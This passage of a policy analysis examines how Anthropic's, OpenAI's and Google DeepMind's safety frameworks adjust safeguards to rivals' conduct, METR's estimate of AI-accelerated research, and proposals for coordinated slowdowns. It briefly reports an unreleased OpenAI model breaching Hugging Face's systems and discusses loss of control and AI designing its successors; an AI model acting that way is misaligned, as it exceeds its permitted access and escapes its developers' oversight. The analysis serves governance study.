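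In a close race where all the rivals are careful, Anthropic has to match them. This commitment applies only if the rivals' safety arguments are strong, so it should provide roughly as much protection as the first commitment. It is hard to learn enough about the rivals to know that the commitment applies.

If the race is close and one rival is careless, neither of these commitments applies, even if every other rival is exemplary. Anthropic would still have to try to copy good safeguards from the careful rivals, carry out its own plans and publish its Risk Reports, but Appendix A would not require it to delay anything. Anthropic uses this situation to explain why it can't commit to more, so it left this gap deliberately.

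Anthropic expects that in many cases it will not know enough to tell whether a scenario applies, and says it will use its best judgment. In those cases, too, it will usually have no duty to delay, because both commitments to delay require clear or strong evidence. Anthropic could instead have promised to delay unless it had evidence that a careless rival was close behind. It would then sometimes have to wait while a careless rival it could not identify caught up, but the current rule gives it little incentive to find out what its rivals are doing.

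For cases outside the table, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. This doesn't commit the company to pausing, because it could consider a pause and decide against it without breaking its word. Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, after readers pointed out that the wording of version 3.0 was unclear.

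### When a model counts as highly capable

A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research and development (R&D). It crosses the threshold if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if there is "dramatic acceleration", which means that Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate they would without much help from AI, and that automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

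Doubling the overall rate of progress requires more than doubling the rate of algorithmic progress if computing power grows at its normal pace. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 81 times. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress.

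*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026), which Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in a personal capacity, extends this calculation. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speed-up. Cotra guesses that the current figure is nearer ten times, because discoveries get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

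The threshold has become harder to cross. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) compared progress only with what the company would expect without AI's help, and required only that the trend could lead to further acceleration. Since July, progress must also be twice the fastest rate Anthropic observed over at least three model generations before AI contributed much, and further acceleration must seem likely. Anthropic explained that it didn't want to count a case where AI merely offset a slowdown from other causes. This is a reasonable way to identify runaway progress, but the first two commitments wouldn't apply in such a case even if AI were doing most of the research.

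### METR's assessment of acceleration

METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR saw performance data for unreleased models but lacked unrestricted access to those models and to Anthropic's internal systems.

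METR concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic had probably been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, had risen 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other developers' models are.

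METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Cotra reads these findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, but they may not quite show that. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. The actual rate is about 1.7 times the rate without AI, and the policy's threshold is double. However, the estimates are too rough to settle such a small difference, and Anthropic can also cross the threshold by expecting a doubling that it has not yet observed.

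Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and say whether its findings depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, but they know where they are relying on it.

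### Which scenario applies now

Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold while preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic warned in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 2 November, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment, on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and the models it expected to build, not on the performance of its current ones.

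A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card (a published safety assessment) for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card's is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

But the difference matters for Appendix A, whose duties apply to highly capable models. If Anthropic meets the threshold because it expects faster progress, it is unclear which model, if any, becomes highly capable, and the company could argue that none of its current models is. The wording of the first scenario weakens that argument because it includes models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", and the company based its November decision on future models.

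Neither statement, as Zinner quotes it, places Anthropic in any of the three scenarios. To claim the first, Anthropic would need clear evidence that nobody else will soon develop a highly capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers METR's finding consistent with what both OpenAI and Anthropic have been saying. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) If OpenAI is accelerating too, Anthropic can hardly have that evidence.

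Anthropic's original share filing, from October, also suggests a close race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement. This is weak evidence about Anthropic's actual lead, because a company has legal reasons to list everything that could go wrong in such a filing. The redactions in METR's report are ambiguous too, since they suggest both that Anthropic knows something its rivals don't and that those rivals are close enough to use it.

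The second scenario would require strong evidence that every competitor near the threshold can contain catastrophic risk. Anthropic has argued that it cannot count on the industry to do this, so it is unlikely to think this condition holds. Most likely, then, neither commitment to delay applies, either because a rival is careless or because Anthropic can't tell whether one is. If so, Appendix A does not require Anthropic to delay even though the company has reached the capability level the appendix was written for.

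Anthropic has made progress on the plans it promised to carry out regardless of competitors. By April it had launched its experimental security projects. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October the company completed its goal of matching or beating its bug bounty participants, almost three months early. The goal covered only the filters against chemical and biological weapons, and the comparison was with bounties on the biological weapons filters.

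*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that on 12 September, during METR's investigation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. In Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, Anthropic will take in embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only together with the rest of the industry.

Anthropic could clear up much of the uncertainty with one paragraph stating which scenario it thinks it is in, how confident it is, and what would change its mind. The paragraph need not reveal technical secrets. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the company is keeping its commitments or has decided they do not apply.

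### What Risk Reports reveal about competitors

Anthropic has to compare itself with competitors in a Risk Report only if it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own marginal risk is small.

The August 2026 report probably did not meet that condition. A security commentary called *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) counts four kinds of threat in the report and says two had become more serious since the previous one, though neither was above "low". Automated R&D also stayed at "low", but with less confidence, partly because Anthropic's models had become too capable for its best tests to measure. These ratings cover Anthropic's own systems, and the industry as a whole could be more dangerous, but a company that rates its own risk as low does not need to justify that risk by pointing to others.

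Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report discusses marginal risk as well as absolute risk. That provides a partial comparison, but marginal risk can be low for reasons that reveal little about any particular competitor. To decide whether Appendix A applies, Anthropic would need to know how capable each rival's next model will be and whether the rival can contain it.

Public information won't settle which developer leads or how good competitors' safeguards are. Anthropic's August report disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Its rivals may also have unreleased models, so comparing public models could easily give the wrong answer about who leads. Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside. According to the security commentary, Anthropic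 took eleven months to notice a gap in one of its own filters for dangerous requests, and it is unlikely to find gaps in a competitor's filters any faster.

Outside reviewers have questioned even Anthropic's reports about itself. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated R&D. METR criticised the company's survey of how staff used its models because the small sample and coarse questions provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence.

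The August report had a related problem. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate of the speedup was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

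METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The public report gave readers little reason to suspect this. The stricter definition had taken effect only a week before 15 July.

The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027. Whether it must get a full external review depends partly on whether Anthropic concludes that a particular model has crossed the threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not request one for the August report.

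Even in a full review, reviewers would see Anthropic's evidence and could question its reasoning about rivals, but they would not have access to the rivals' models or private safety arguments. An evaluator that worked with several developers could make the comparison, and METR has already tested models for both Anthropic and OpenAI. With enough access to each developer, such an evaluator could say whether one had a clear lead, or whether all those near the threshold could contain the risk, without publishing anyone's secrets. Appendix A would then be much more likely to bind Anthropic, but its rivals would have to agree to give the evaluator access.

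## Clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind that adjust safeguards to rivals' conduct

Anthropic's Appendix A is meant to make the company more careful when its rivals are careful. The clauses in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's plans mainly allow each company to relax its safeguards if a rival is careless. OpenAI may do so only under certain conditions, while Google DeepMind treats rivals' safeguards as one of several factors in deciding how much protection is enough.

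### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI promises not to deploy it without adequate safeguards. A model at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI promises to have safeguards in place during development as well. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

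The clause on rivals applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability, but only if it:

- judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

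Unlike Anthropic's former escape clause, OpenAI's sets a minimum for safeguards, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to press for regulation. The minimum depends on the rival's safeguards. If the rival has almost none, OpenAI could stay more protective with very few of its own. The only real limit would then be the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI doesn't define a "meaningful" increase in that risk.

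OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. Top leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The clause does not require anyone outside OpenAI to check the comparison with the rival, and it is unclear how much capacity OpenAI has to check it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

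Rivals can also affect OpenAI's safeguards without the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the existing risk from other companies' models above the same thresholds, using public evidence of how well protected those models are. Unlike under the clause, OpenAI doesn't have to confirm anything rigorously or stay more protective than other companies. If a poorly protected rival model makes the existing risk high, the group could accept weaker safeguards without formally adjusting OpenAI's requirements. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, which might reveal the comparison, but it may redact or summarise that reasoning.

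### Whether the 2025 version still applies

In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model then in development. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity and still linked to the April 2025 version. The first Critical model therefore seems to have arrived before the update.

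So the 2025 clause was apparently still in force in September. OpenAI's announcement of the coming changes, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), does not mention what will happen to the clause.

OpenAI's clause is especially vague for Critical models. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but doesn't specify them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on LessWrong, noted that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has relaxed its Critical standard without knowing what that standard was.

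OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate document for complying with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. On publishing it in May, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document's section on accepting risk doesn't mention rivals' safeguards. It says OpenAI will not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. Any relaxation under the rival clause would have to pass this test too, although OpenAI has a lot of freedom in deciding what is acceptable.

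### Google's comparisons with other models

The newest version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* listed on Google DeepMind's web page for it is version 3.1, from April 2026. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model without protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and some lower levels for less severe risks.

Before releasing a model that people could misuse at one of these levels, Google has to judge that the remaining risk is acceptable. One factor it may consider is what other public models can do and how well protected they are. For example, Google says that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

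Google also compares itself with others when deciding how well to protect model weights from theft. It recommends a security level for each critical capability, but can accept a lower level if it judges its security adequate, for example because that security matches or exceeds the security of other models with similar capabilities. Google doesn't say whether the comparison is with the best protected of those models or the worst. It may also adjust a recommended level if its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

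For models that can greatly speed up or automate AI research, Google leaves other companies' models out of the factors for judging deployment safeguards, but still considers how well those models are protected when judging security. Google recommends roughly RAND's fourth security level for a model that can fully automate the work of its AI researchers, but stresses that the whole field must adopt this level. Under the framework, it could accept lower security for such a model if similar models elsewhere were no better protected.

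Google's reason is that some protections have much less social value if only some developers adopt them. This reasoning is most convincing for theft, because a thief who wants a dangerous model needs to steal only one. In an earlier version of the framework, Google stated more broadly that its adoption of the protocols could depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025.

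The framework leaves the final decision to an "appropriate governance function", which it does not name. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls the new governance section thin and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Google aims to tell governments about a model at a critical level if it poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", but this would not cover a relaxation of safeguards that Google considered acceptable.

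| | OpenAI, version 2 | Google, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| When rivals matter | Another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Other models have similar capabilities, and their protections are weaker or no better |
| Evidence needed | Rigorous confirmation | Not specified |
| Who decides | Top leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group and oversight by a board committee | An unnamed governance function |
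| What the company must disclose | The change, and information showing that its safeguards are still stronger | No specific duty to announce that rivals affected the decision |
| Minimum protection | More than the rival has, without meaningfully increasing overall risk | Whatever keeps the risk acceptable; for security, matching similar models can be enough |

The table covers OpenAI's formal clause, not the looser comparison its Safety Advisory Group can make.

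Both companies measure at least some dangerous capabilities against a fixed baseline. For its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the help available from 2021 tools. For its misuse levels, Google uses a world without generative AI as the baseline. A rival's release can therefore change the safeguards a model needs, but not whether the model crosses those thresholds.

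### Meta and other developers

A rival's release may have a larger effect at Meta. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a 2025 GovAI study by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, quotes Meta's framework, under which a model meets its critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If this test is read literally, two companies could release equally dangerous models and each could say that its own was not critical, because the other's would have made the catastrophe possible anyway. The study says it is unclear how Meta applies the test.

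Microsoft considers how much its models add beyond what other available tools offer, including models whose weights anyone can download. Amazon looks for "material uplift" beyond public research and existing tools, and those tools might include other companies' models.

As of October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety plans. Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. They list no such wording for Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia or Shanghai AI Lab, though those seven plans may still depend on unstated assumptions about rivals.

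### The argument from marginal risk

Companies often have good reason to measure marginal risk, because it is usually easier to estimate how much a model adds to a danger than how large the whole danger is. But using a competitor's model as the baseline is unusual.

The argument for adjusting safeguards to rivals' conduct is the same one behind Anthropic's old escape clause. Once a rival has released a capable model with weak safeguards, strong safeguards elsewhere will prevent few attacks. They still cost money, delay releases and annoy legitimate users, so a company may reasonably question their value.

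Williams and colleagues identify three conditions that this argument needs:

- **Awareness.** Attackers must know about the rival's model and what it can do. Otherwise they may try a better-known model first, and succeed if its developer has relaxed.
- **Easy switching.** Attackers must be able to move to the rival's model without much trouble. Downloading a model and running it can take more computing power and skill than using a chatbot.
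- **No benefit from combining models.** If two models have different strengths, an attacker may be able to do more with both than with either alone.

Williams and colleagues consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold. Even if all three hold, a company still needs to know that the rival's model is as capable as its own and less well protected. Rivals may exaggerate what their models can do and keep some safeguards secret. A company under commercial pressure could easily overestimate a rival's model and underestimate its safeguards, and both mistakes would favour relaxing the company's own safeguards.

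#### Accidents that grow with use

The argument fails for accidents, such as a model giving harmful health advice. People harmed by one company's model would not otherwise have been harmed by another's, so accidents increase with the number of people exposed.

Suppose a careless company has 100 million users and its model seriously harms five in every million each year, or 500 people. A careful company has 400 million users and its model harms one in a million, or 400 people. If the careful company relaxes its safeguards until its model harms four in a million, it is still safer per user than its rival, but it now harms 1,600 people a year, and the total rises from 900 to 2,100. A minimum like OpenAI's, which requires a company only to stay more protective than its rival, would allow this increase, so the condition about overall risk would have to prevent it.

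Most accidents like these are too small for OpenAI's framework, which covers only severe harm. But the same reasoning applies to losing control of a model, which is severe enough to be covered. As in the earlier five-developer example, each developer adds its own risk. Williams and colleagues also say that several escaped models could make one another more dangerous.

Google's decision to leave rivals out of its deployment factors for AI research models fits this reasoning well. OpenAI's clause applies equally to self-improvement and biological weapons. Its condition about overall risk should block most relaxations of safeguards for self-improvement, but OpenAI would have to recognize how the two risks differ when applying it.

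### How small relaxations add up

Suppose two developers' safeguards each stop 99% of attempts to get dangerous help, and each developer thinks that being half a percentage point weaker than the other adds negligible risk. Developer A relaxes its safeguards until they stop 98.5%. Developer B sees this and relaxes to 98%. A then goes to 97.5%, B to 97%, and so on. After ten relaxations each, A stops 89.5% and B stops 89%. About 11% of attempts now succeed instead of 1%, although each relaxation left a developer only half a point below the other.

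OpenAI's minimum would prevent this if both developers adopted it and each knew how protective the other's safeguards were. Only the developer with stronger safeguards could relax them, and only to a level still above the other's, so if the two started equal, neither could relax.

But the minimum doesn't work if the developers underestimate each other. Suppose each developer's estimate of the share of attempts the other stops is one percentage point too low, and each relaxes its safeguards to half a point above its estimate. If B stops 99% of attempts, A thinks B stops 98% and relaxes to 98.5%. B then thinks A stops 97.5% and relaxes to 98%. Their safeguards weaken exactly as before, and each developer believes at every step that it is the more careful one. OpenAI's promise to share information is therefore important, because the developers would stop relaxing their safeguards if they shared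 enough to correct each other's estimates.

Williams and colleagues call this gradual decline a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe a faster one, in which a single careless company leads many others to lower their safeguards at once. If one of five developers stops only 60% of attempts, the other four could all relax to 61% and still meet the requirement to be more protective. This could happen even if every developer judged the others correctly. Each of the four would still have to persuade itself that overall risk had not meaningfully increased, but could do so by pointing to the fifth.

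### What the EU Code and other law allow

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Code appears to permit some comparison with other models, according to Williams and colleagues, one of whom, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in drafting it. Commitment 6, on security, seems to let a developer measure its security risk against open models, which anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally capable one is freely available.

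The Code is less clear on whether a developer can also use comparisons to justify weaker safety measures (Commitment 5), such as filters against misuse. Its permission for security seems narrower than the one in Google's framework, which allows comparison with any similar model, including one whose weights are secret but poorly guarded. A developer who relied on such a comparison in Europe would be taking a legal risk.

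Regulators in other industries rarely accept the argument. Williams and colleagues doubt that an aviation company could persuade its regulator to allow weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulation does compare new systems with existing ones, but it requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art, so the baseline is good practice rather than the worst competitor.

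A company that uses one of these clauses might also be easier to sue. It would have recognised a danger and then weakened its protection against it, so it could hardly claim later that the harm was unforeseeable. Blaming its competitors would not always work either. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker at five asbestos mines in turn, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. The study does not offer a full legal analysis, so this is only a possible risk.

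### The case for having a clause

A company that promises to keep strict safeguards whatever its rivals do may be unable to keep that promise once a careless competitor starts taking its customers. It will then probably drop the safeguards under pressure. An adjustment clause written in advance can at least require the company to announce the change and keep some minimum protection. Outsiders can also see from the clause that the safeguards depend on what rivals do.

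This defence works well for OpenAI's formal clause, which has such conditions, but less well for Google's comparisons. A company that can treat a rival's weak safeguards as one factor in an internal judgement may never have to tell anyone that it has relaxed its own.

The defence also assumes that the strict rule is unworkable. OpenAI's conduct in August suggests that a company can accept considerable delays and extra computing on its own. After one of its unreleased models breached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and tests of Astra raised concern, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer, and many other Astra workloads stayed paused until they met stricter security requirements. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20%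 as much computing power as the monitored models. It announced these measures without making any of them conditional on its rivals' conduct.

That was a short test, soon after an embarrassing incident, and OpenAI might not accept a year of such delays. But neither company's framework requires it to show that strict safeguards have become unworkable before relaxing them. Adding that requirement would keep the benefit of the clause while making it harder to use the clause to save money. METR's original advice similarly allowed an exception only after a developer had tried everything else.

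### OpenAI's promise to help a careful rival

In its 2018 charter, by contrast, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shares its values, and to help it instead, if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI). The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but says a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years.

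OpenAI's charter gives it a reason to stop racing against a careful rival, but its Preparedness Framework can also give it a reason to be less careful when a rival is careless. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader cuts safety most when the runner-up is close behind, so a runner-up that withdrew and offered its help could make the leader much safer. The leader wouldn't have to promise anything in return, which avoids the deadlock in which every developer waits for the others to stop.

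OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival shared its values, took safety seriously enough and was close enough to success. A company that wants to keep competing has an incentive to decide that the rival does not qualify. The condition for helping a rival would also be hard to apply in a close race. If OpenAI and a rival each had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, it would be hard to say that the rival was getting there first. Helping one careful rival would also not stop careless ones.

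It is unclear whether the promise in OpenAI's 2018 charter still binds the company, because its public policy agenda from June says that five core principles guide its work (OpenAI, 2026). The question has had more practical importance since Anthropic announced in November that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. OpenAI could resolve it by saying whether the promise still applies and who would decide that a rival had met its terms.

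## Company leaders' promises to slow down if others do

OpenAI's charter covers the case where one careful rival gets ahead. In 2026 the heads of several frontier developers began talking about all slowing down together. Some of their statements are only personal opinions and others come close to company commitments, but none specifies everything a joint slowdown would need.

### What the leaders said

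At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, the journalist Emily Chang asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in. He answered "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. His answer was about what he would advocate and didn't commit his company to stopping. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes him as chairman by September, and his answer doesn't bind whoever runs the company now.

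According to Semafor, Hassabis later proposed that the United States create a standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch. If testing uncovered major risks, the leading developers could coordinate a slowdown.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic also said at Davos that he would prefer a slower pace, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slowed down. Enforcement is a stricter condition than verification because it requires penalizing cheating as well as detecting it.

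When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he promised to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. Sam Altman posted a reply the same day, writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He added that OpenAI would admit evaluators on similar terms. Oreskovic reports that a day earlier, an interviewer had asked Altman why he didn't get in a room with Amodei, Hassabis and Elon Musk to agree on a safety plan. Altman said he thought that would happen.

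Two days after his first post, Altman wrote that OpenAI now prepares safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) before any training run that it expects to increase capability significantly. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) also quotes him as saying that OpenAI does not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin this work.

Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, wrote only "Dario is right", according to *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026). In July he had made a more specific proposal, that rival developers review one another's frontier models before release and the government step in only as a last resort, according to *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

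The table compares these statements with one that Anthropic published in June.

| Statement | Who must join | Proof required | What starts and ends the slowdown | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, January | Every company and country | None given | Not specified; he later suggested starting when tests find major risks | Hassabis, as an advocate |
| Amodei, January | Foreign developers as well as American ones | An enforceable agreement | Not specified | Nobody, since he stated a preference |
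| Anthropic, June | Other developers at or near the frontier, in several countries | Each can verify that the others have slowed or stopped | Left open | Anthropic, but only as an expectation |
| Altman, September | Nobody, for evaluators and safety cases; other leading developers, for a joint slowdown | Evaluators could provide some | Not specified for a joint slowdown | OpenAI, for evaluators and safety cases |
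| Musk, September | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Musk, as a supporter |

Altman's two definite promises are the firmest entries in the table, and OpenAI can keep both without anyone else's cooperation. But neither limits the pace of development by itself, and their effect depends on what OpenAI does when a safety case looks weak or an evaluator objects.

### Anthropic's statement of June 2026

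Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* contains the statement with the most complete terms. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote the essay for the Anthropic Institute, the company's group for studying AI's effects on society. They report that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though they think this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

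Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures. Progress could stall, AI could do most of the research while people choose its direction, or AI systems could design their own successors without people. They think we are heading toward the second, but they take the third seriously because small flaws in a model's goals could compound over generations until people lose control. They would therefore like the world to have the option of slowing down.

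Favaro and Clark write that if there were systems for verifying a slowdown, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions. Someone would also have to decide what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who settles disputes, and Favaro and Clark leave these questions open.

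They acknowledge that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, that the chips and data have many other uses, and that a company that secretly continued could take the lead. They cite the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as evidence that countries can verify limits on a complex technology, but add that such arrangements took decades to build.

The word "expect" makes the statement much weaker. If the condition were met and Anthropic carried on anyway, it would only have made a wrong prediction about itself, and it could say that circumstances had changed. Anthropic could easily have made the statement firmer when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in July, but the three commitments in that policy's appendix on competitors do not include this one.

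"At or near the frontier" also needs a definition. If it covers only three American companies, a slowdown is much easier to arrange but leaves out China. If it covers every company within a year of the leaders, one reluctant company can prevent the condition from ever being met.

### Campaigns for a pledge

Campaigners had been asking for promises like these for years. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), this was because none could be confident the others would follow. Musk signed the letter but announced xAI less than four months later, which is a reason not to read too much into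 his three words in September.

In a later protest with a smaller demand, Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in September 2025. He wanted Hassabis to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other major AI companies agreed to stop too. Google DeepMind did not make the pledge.

Hassabis gave a similar-sounding answer at Davos four months later, but Chang had asked him about a much harder condition, that every company and every country agree. Trazzi's pledge would have needed agreement from perhaps half a dozen companies. A leader can safely say yes to Chang's condition because it will almost certainly never be met. For campaigners who want a useful pledge, who must join therefore matters as much as what is promised.

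By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees at the companies had signed a petition making the same request. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

### Two games

Transformer and Axios both describe the developers as being in a prisoner's dilemma. What a conditional promise can achieve depends heavily on whether that description is right.

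Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. In each cell below, the first number is how good the result is for A and the second is how good it is for B, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed.

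A's promise to slow down if B does changes nothing here, because once B has slowed down, A does better by breaking its promise. Enforcement can change this. If a company loses 2 points for breaking the agreement, racing earns it 2 points instead of 4 when its rival slows down, and 0 instead of 2 when its rival races. Slowing down is then the better choice in both cases.

**Assurance game**

| | B slows | B races |
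|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only difference is that the 3s and 4s are swapped. Each company now prefers a joint slowdown to racing ahead alone, perhaps because it thinks the extra danger outweighs the commercial advantage. A will slow if it is sure that B will, and race if it expects B to race. Both outcomes are stable, and a promise can help the companies reach the better one.

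If p is the probability that B slows, A's expected payoff is 1 + 3p from slowing and 2 + p from racing, so A should slow if p is above one half. If A has four rivals and any one of them can spoil the result, the probability that all four slow must be above one half. If their decisions are independent, each must be at least 84% likely to slow.

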